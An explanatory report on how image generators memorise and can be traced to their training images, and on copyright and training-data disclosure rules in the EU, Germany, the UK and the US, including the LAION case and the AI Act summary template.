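Removing all of an artist's work doesn't always remove the artist's influence either. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked Dai about David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*. Even with no Hockneys in the data, parodies and pictures that show the painting in the background could let a model generate something like it. Hockney's own files would then count as unnecessary in the experiment, although the remaining sources all derive from the painting.

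In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the law professor James Grimmelmann concludes more modestly that reliable attribution would have shown whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence, and that people will now need other ways to find out.

### Testing whether an image was in the training data

Membership inference is a way to test whether a developer trained a model on a particular picture, which may be all a photographer wants to know. A positive result does not show that the model can reproduce the picture or that any output depends on it.

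*GenAI Confessions* (2025) describes a test that needs only the ability to use the model. The test adds noise to a picture and has the model restore it. The result tends to stay closer to the original if the picture was in the training data. This worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1 after fine-tuning on 100 of the researchers' own images. It also worked on 74 training images of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Carlini and colleagues had already extracted copies of these from the model, so they were the easiest cases. An ordinary picture among billions should be much harder to detect.

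Traces of training data can exist without any copying. *Where Rectified Flows Leak* finds that as flow models train, the gap between how well they reconstruct training data and other data grows, while the usual quality measures stay stable.

A convincing test also needs comparison pictures that match the suspected ones except that they were not used in training. These are difficult to find afterwards, since unused pictures may also differ in age, subject or source. Majhi and Bagchi cite an argument by Zhang and colleagues that nobody can prove a picture was in the training data without random selection beforehand. A photographer could arrange this by preparing pairs of similar pictures, publishing one of each pair at random and keeping the other private.

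### A few thousand images, repeated hundreds of times

None of the studies above tests a model fine-tuned on a small set of images chosen for their general beauty, and there seems to be no published measurement of memorisation, membership or attribution for such a model. The nearest evidence suggests that memorisation is a real possibility. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 2,500 ordinary captioned photographs for 500 passes, which is close to Emu's 2,000 images and up to 480 passes. They wanted a model that copies its training images so that they could test a method for suppressing the copies. They prompted it with the exact training captions, and they reported average similarity rather than how many of the 2,500 images it could reproduce.

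Majhi and Bagchi measured the effect of dataset size by training small models from scratch on tiny photographs and generating 500 pictures with each model.

| Training images | Copies among 500 pictures | Different images copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000, trained three times as long | 24 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The change happens close to the capacity estimated by a rough formula in the CommonCanvas supplement. For these models, which have 3.9 million weights and use pictures of 3 × 32 × 32 numbers each, the formula gives about 1,270 images. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it gives about 13,000 images, four times as many as Alchemist contains, so by this estimate the model could memorise the whole set. However, fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode other things, and it may stop before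 memorisation begins.

It is harder to judge when memorisation begins. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on 10,000 LAION images. After 8,192 steps its pictures were still as varied as the dataset, but by 262,144 steps it had begun to memorise. Sharma and Martiniani cite work by Bonnaire and colleagues in which the time before memorisation grows roughly in proportion to dataset size. If so, memorisation of 2,000 images would begin between about 1,600 and 52,000 steps. Emu's limit of 15,000 steps lies inside that range, so the estimate doesn't show whether Emu's fine-tuning stopped before memorisation began.

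The tuning method also affects how much a model memorises. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a finding that LoRA adapters memorise more as their rank, and so the number of added weights, increases. In *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), all four tuning methods tended to memorise the images when there were only 10, so the choice of method hardly helped. Detailed captions written for each picture, like Emu's, may add to the risk if a specific caption can lead the model to reproduce the image it was paired with.

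A fine-tuned model can also keep what its base model memorised. Realistic Vision 5.1 is a community fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which continues the training of version 1.4. Majhi and Bagchi found 30 memorised images in Realistic Vision, 29 of which were among the 36 they had found in version 1.4. A copy produced by a fine-tuned model may therefore come from an earlier stage of training that whoever fine-tuned it knows nothing about.

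It is much easier to trace a generated image to the selected set as a whole than to individual pictures in it. Anyone who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can run both versions with the same prompt and starting noise, then compare the outputs to see the set's effect. A random 100 of Emu's 2,000 images produced most of its improvement, which suggests that many of the pictures teach the model the same things. Removing any one would therefore probably change the general look very little. A distinctive building or face that appears in only one picture could still be traceable to it.

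Yandex published Alchemist's images and prompts, along with an open model tuned on them, BAGEL-7B-MoT Alchemist, which makes a first test of memorisation possible. A researcher could generate 20 pictures from each of the 3,350 prompts, measure their similarity to the matching images, and repeat this with the untuned BAGEL. The untuned model is needed for comparison because a detailed prompt alone produces some resemblance, and the base model may have trained on some of the same images.

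Dai and Gifford's codes would also make attribution within Alchemist practical. Fourteen models allow 3,432 codes, enough to give each of the 3,350 images its own. A researcher could fine-tune 14 copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on a different half of Alchemist and for half the usual number of steps, so that each image is still used about as often. At Yandex's reported 12 GPU-hours for a full run, this would take about 84 GPU-hours, compared with 40,200 for leaving out each image in turn. The result would cover only the influence of fine-tuning, since all 14 copies would have the same pre-trained weights. To test whether one photographer's work had a recognisable effect on the output, the researcher could switch off the copies trained on that photographer's pictures and compare the result with switching off those trained on random groups of pictures of the same size.

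## What the law asks of developers

A developer copies a training image several times before the model generates anything, by downloading the file, storing it, converting it to a latent and reading it during training. Anyone who publishes the weights may also be distributing images that the model has memorised. Copyright law treats these as separate acts, so a court can allow one and forbid another. Newer laws also require developers to publish information about their training data, even where the copying was lawful.

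### One photograph in LAION-5B

In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of a picture by the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke from an agency's website. LAION's software checked that the picture matched its description, then added the link and description to the dataset. Kneschke sued to stop the copying. *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), published by the picture agency association CEPIC, gives the Federal Court of Justice's account of the dispute in English.

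The case depends on two exceptions in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Both allow copying without permission for text and data mining, which means automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns and correlations. Germany has put both into its Copyright Act.

| | General exception | Research exception |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Article 4 | Article 3 |
| German Copyright Act | Section 44b | Section 60d |
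| Who may copy | Anyone | Research organisations, mainly non-commercial ones |
| Which works | Those the copier can lawfully access | Those the copier can lawfully access |
| Can the owner opt out? | Yes, but for works online only in machine-readable form | No |

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*, the judges accepted LAION's check as mining for scientific research, so Kneschke could not opt out. They also thought that an owner could use ordinary language to opt out under the general exception. That would have helped Kneschke in a case about commercial mining, because the agency's website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

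In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal and went further in LAION's favour. It reasoned as follows:

1. LAION made a copy when it downloaded the preview, and neither Kneschke nor the agency had agreed to this.
2. The general exception covered the copy. The picture was lawfully accessible online, and finding out whether an image fits its description counts as extracting information.
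3. The agency's prohibition was not a valid opt-out, because Kneschke had not shown that a machine could read such a sentence in 2021.
4. The research exception covered the copy as well. LAION is a research organisation, and it built the dataset by a methodical process that others can verify. Companies may use the result too, but the judges saw that as a normal consequence of publishing it openly.

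A company that trains on LAION-5B needs its own legal basis for the copies it downloads, because the list contains only links to images. It cannot rely on the exception that lets the non-profit behind the list collect images for research even when their owners have opted out.

The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to AFP's report, in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a copy. The remaining question is whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. The wording of Section 44b is a problem for Kneschke's argument because it covers the analysis of "one or more" works.

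Koch also explained that the court must refer open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Six days later, Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, reported that the German judges were poised to do so. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) dates the decision to 17 December 2026. The judges could settle the case then or refer questions to the Court of Justice, which would probably delay a final ruling by a year or more.

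### Opt-outs that a machine can read

Other European courts have been strict about the form of an opt-out. Taylor Wessing lists a May 2026 ruling in which Danish appeal judges, citing the Hamburg appeal ruling, refused to recognise an opt-out written in ordinary language in a property site's HTML. In 2024 an Amsterdam court held that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI programs was not a valid opt-out.

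If these readings hold, many existing signals have little legal force. A ban on scraping that appears only in a site's terms would fail under the Danish ruling. Naming a few crawlers in robots.txt, as many sites do, may not be enough under the Amsterdam ruling. A rule against all crawlers would be clearer, but it would also shut out search engines, which would hurt photographers who sell pictures online.

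According to the Federal Court's summary, the Hamburg appeal judges asked whether a machine could read the agency's sentence in 2021. Language models can now read a terms page, so a photographer whose pictures were downloaded in 2026 could argue that the same sentence is now machine-readable. Taylor Wessing reads the ruling more strictly, as requiring a signal that software can also act on. Which reading is correct may be one of the questions for the EU Court of Justice.

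The Hamburg judges also put the burden of proof on the owner. Kneschke had to prove what the agency's website showed to software in 2021, when nobody was keeping dated copies of terms and robots.txt files for this purpose. Saving copies when downloading the images would help whichever side is right.

### Why a ruling on a dataset does not settle training

At the September hearing, Koch stressed that the case concerned only the dataset and that it made no difference whether anyone later trained a model on it. The Hamburg appeal judges had taken the same position. They found that comparing an image with its description already counted as mining, so they did not need to decide whether training does too. Taylor Wessing's summary nevertheless describes the exceptions as covering model training too. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025), the ruling does not address liability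 for later training. This narrower reading fits the Federal Court's account better.

A victory for LAION would therefore not be enough to clear a company like Stability AI, which could not rely on the research exception for commercial work. The company would have to show that training counts as mining, and it would need to have respected any valid opt-outs in place when it made its own downloads.

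Judges and advisers disagree about training. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, in a case about song lyrics and ChatGPT. According to a headnote in Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), the court held that the general exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but not copies made during training. An appeal is pending.

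A year later an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice reached roughly the opposite view. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) considers a Hungarian publisher's claim that Google used its news articles for the Gemini chatbot. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar thinks the general exception usually permits training on protected works, within limits such as lawful access, which rules out obvious pirate sites. The judges often follow such opinions but don't have to. Szpunar also advised them not to answer the training questions in this case, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained on the publisher's articles. If they agree, a binding answer will have to wait for another case.

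Article 4 provides an exception to the right of reproduction, but publishing images is a separate act. LAION needed only that exception because it published links, whereas MONET distributes the images themselves. An exception for copying images to analyse them doesn't obviously cover giving those copies to the public. Even if a court rules in LAION's favour, MONET could be in a weaker legal position than LAION's dataset, despite being better documented.

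### When the weights are a copy

The Munich judges also decided that a model itself contains a reproduction of a work if someone can extract the work from its weights, even if that takes further steps. They held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics that users obtained with simple prompts.

On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty had argued that Stability AI imported such a copy into the UK when it made the model available there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But the claim failed because, as Getty had conceded, the model did not store Getty's photographs and never had.

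The Munich court found that the lyrics were in the model, while the London court proceeded on the agreed fact that the photographs were not. The evidence on memorisation suggests that these rulings are compatible, because a model can memorise some of its training data and not the rest. Under the Munich court's reasoning, Stable Diffusion's weights would be a copy of the roughly one hundred images that Carlini and colleagues extracted, and of others like them, but not of most of the billions of images in the training data.

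A model is more likely to memorise images from a small selected set, because it trains on each one hundreds of times. If the tuned model can reproduce many of them, a court that followed the Munich ruling could treat its weights as copies of those images, and anyone who offered the weights for download would be distributing the copies. The developer's best protection would be to test the tuned model for copies before release, or to use only images whose makers have agreed to their use.

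Getty dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by training on its pictures, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about generated images, partly because Stability AI had agreed to block certain prompts. Getty won on trade marks, but only for earlier versions of the model that produced pictures with its watermark. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was taking its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Since the training claim is gone, even a win for Getty would not settle whether developers may train on web images in Britain.

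Where the training happens may therefore decide a case before anyone examines the data. The Munich Regional Court has been less willing to let location decide. In LG München I (2026), its judgment of 31 July on GEMA's claim against the music generator Suno, the court prohibited copying five pieces of music and the chorus of a sixth to train a model, and applied the ban to copying in the United States.

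### The American cases

The United States has no special exception for data mining. Developers there usually rely on fair use, a general defence that courts assess case by case.

Artists filed *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the oldest American suit over image generators, in January 2023. The defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed the main copyright claims to continue, including the theory that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of the artists' works. At that stage a judge decides only whether a claim is plausible, so Orrick did not rule on what the model's weights contain. He dismissed a separate claim that the companies had unlawfully removed credits and copyright notices.

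On 28 September 2026 Judge Orrick granted the artists' request for more time, and PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the new hearing date as 29 September 2027. At that hearing he will consider whether the artists may sue on behalf of a wider group and whether he can decide any claims without a trial.

In a newer suit, the automotive photography company Evox Productions accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its car photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. The complaint dates from 2026, and no court has tested the allegation. If Evox can show that its photographs were in the training data, it need not prove that any generated car came from a particular photograph. Attribution decay is therefore a smaller obstacle to a claim about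 copying during training than to a claim about an output.

Older models probably attract suits partly because owners can search LAION's public lists for their work, which they can't do for most newer models.

A ruling by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, may affect these cases, although it does not bind Orrick in California. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* describes the decision, which went against a defunct legal research company. The judges took care to say that the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases anyway.

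### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before the duty took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

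A provider who releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information about its design and use, doesn't have to write the technical file for regulators or the documentation for companies that build on the model. The provider still has to publish the training-data summary and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and respecting valid opt-outs from data mining. Court rulings on machine-readable opt-outs therefore also affect what an open developer's policy must cover.

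An image model falls under these rules if it counts as general-purpose. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use a rough test: the model can generate images or video from text, or can generate language, and its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A developer can estimate the number from the hardware:

$$C = 3600\,h\,p\,u$$

Here $h$ is the number of GPU-hours, $p$ is the processor's peak speed in operations per second, and $u$ is the share of that speed it reached on average. CompVis reports 150,000 hours for Stable Diffusion 1, on processors with a peak of about $3.12\times10^{14}$. At 40% of peak,

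$$C = 3600 \times 150{,}000 \times 3.12\times10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 6.7\times10^{22}$$

This is about two-thirds of the threshold. The model would pass it only if the processors had averaged about 60% of their peak speed. The test is indicative, so a model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it can do a wide enough range of tasks. But the example shows that the developer of a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images, and used by a very large number of people, could have no duty to summarise its training data. This becomes more likely as training becomes more efficient.

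The Commission's template for covered providers has three parts. The first gives general facts about the provider, the model and the approximate amount of data. The second lists the data sources: public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data, synthetic data and any others. The third describes how the provider dealt with opt-outs and removed illegal content. The summary has to cover all stages of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning.

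### Tuning on 3,000 images

Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as training the original did. Yandex's tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Alchemist's 3,350 images gives a realistic figure for the computing someone would need to fine-tune a downloaded model on 3,000 beautiful photographs.

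| | GPU-hours | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Training Stable Diffusion 1 | 150,000 | 100% |
| One-third threshold | 50,000 | 33.3% |
| Tuning on 3,350 images | 12 | 0.008% |

The tuner used less than 1/4,000 of the computing needed to reach the threshold. Reaching it with the same images would mean training on each one about half a million times instead of 119, which would ruin the model. If the tuner can't find out how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of the general one, or about $3.3\times10^{22}$ operations. At the same 40% of peak, the 12 GPU-hours come to about $5\times10^{18}$ operations, which is still far below it. The tuner is therefore not a provider and does not have to publish a summary under the Act, although copyright law still applies to the 3,000 photographs.

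A compute test suits the Act's focus on capability, since a few GPU-hours of training seldom add much of it. But it is a poor way to tell whose pictures shaped a model's look, because a small fine-tuning set can change that look, as Emu's did.

If the company that pre-trained the model does the tuning itself, as Meta did with Emu, its summary must include the fine-tuning data, but the template sorts sources largely by size. For a model pre-trained on 100 million publicly available images, the 3,000 fine-tuning images would appear as follows.

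| Part of the template | Rule | What readers would learn about the 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of images | Choose a range, such as 1 million to 1 billion | Nothing: the range stays the same |
| Public datasets | Name each one that holds more than 3% of the public data of its type | Nothing specific: the set would need about 3 million images to be named |
| Private datasets from others | Describe in general terms, unless the dataset is publicly known | Perhaps a phrase such as "licensed photographs" |
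| Scraped websites | List the top 10% of domains by amount of content; smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer | A site's name, if it supplied enough other images |

A developer doesn't have to name a public set of 3,000 images, which is a thousand times smaller than the threshold. Even if all the images came from one photographer's website, the domain would probably not be listed. The template also doesn't require developers to disclose that they chose images by quality. A developer could remove 97% of a web collection with an aesthetic cut-off, or have staff pick the best 2,000 photographs by hand, and comply without mentioning either. Developers who want to say more can use the optional fields.

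The fine-tuning set would be most visible if the tuner did count as a provider. A modifier's duties cover only the modification, so the 3,000 images would be all of the new training data, far above the 3% threshold. The Commission could get the same result for everyone by having providers report each training stage separately, with its own total. That would take one more table and would not require anyone to publish individual images.

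### California: a general summary

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, has no compute threshold. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, free or paid. The developer must post documentation on its website with a high-level summary of the datasets. Twelve items are compulsory, among them:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
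- the number of data points, which can be a range;
- whether the data includes works under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed it;
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose;
- when the data was collected and first used.

Under this law, the person with 3,000 photographs could well count as a developer if their tuning visibly changes the model's pictures. The definition includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, and the law lists fine-tuning among the changes that can amount to a substantial modification. The tuner would then have to describe the 3,000 images, though probably not the base model's data, because the law covers data "used by the developer". A short web page would be enough. For a selected set of images, that page could be more informative than the EU summary of a model a thousand times larger.

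AB 2013 requires too little detail. A developer can answer that its images come from public websites, number between 100 million and a billion, and include works under copyright. Almost every web collection fits that description, so a photographer learns nothing from it about any particular picture. The item on cleaning and modification could reveal an aesthetic filter, but "we removed low-quality images" would probably be a sufficient answer. The law also sets no penalty of its own and names no agency to enforce it. Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to overturn it, arguing among other things that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets.

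### California: an answer for each owner

AB 412, a bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would go further by requiring developers to document the copyrighted works they know they used and to answer owners who ask whether a registered work was among them. The Assembly passed the bill in 2025, and the Senate carried it over into 2026. California's two-year session ended on 31 August 2026, so any bill that had not passed both houses by then must be reintroduced.

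Supporters of a duty to answer, including performers' and artists' organisations, argue that a right is of little use to someone who can't find out whether anybody has infringed it. Owners often have to sue before they can obtain the training data. That costs more than most photographers could recover, and Getty's case shows that even a large agency can lack the evidence it needs. A duty to answer would move some of the cost to whoever has the data.

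The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objects that information about who owns a work often does not exist. No complete database links works to their owners. Many works are unregistered, several people can own parts of one work, and registration records were not designed for matching against billions of files. The group expects large companies to cope by signing licensing deals, while small developers and open projects drop out.

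Web collections contain few copyright notices or clear licences, which supports much of this objection. A developer required to name the owner of every picture in MONET would fail even with an honest effort.

But an owner who sends in a picture has supplied the missing information, and the developer only has to check whether that picture, or a close copy, is in the training set. An index of SSCD embeddings for all of MONET would take about 208 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk, though the matches would need some human checking. For old models whose developers kept neither the files nor the embeddings, the foundation is right that nobody can reconstruct an answer. Developers of new models can avoid this problem by computing the index when they download the images and keeping it.

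The objection is weaker still for a few thousand selected photographs, because a developer can research their origins by hand. A law limited to fine-tuning images would require much less of a small developer than AB 412 does, and it would cover the images that most affect how a model's output looks.
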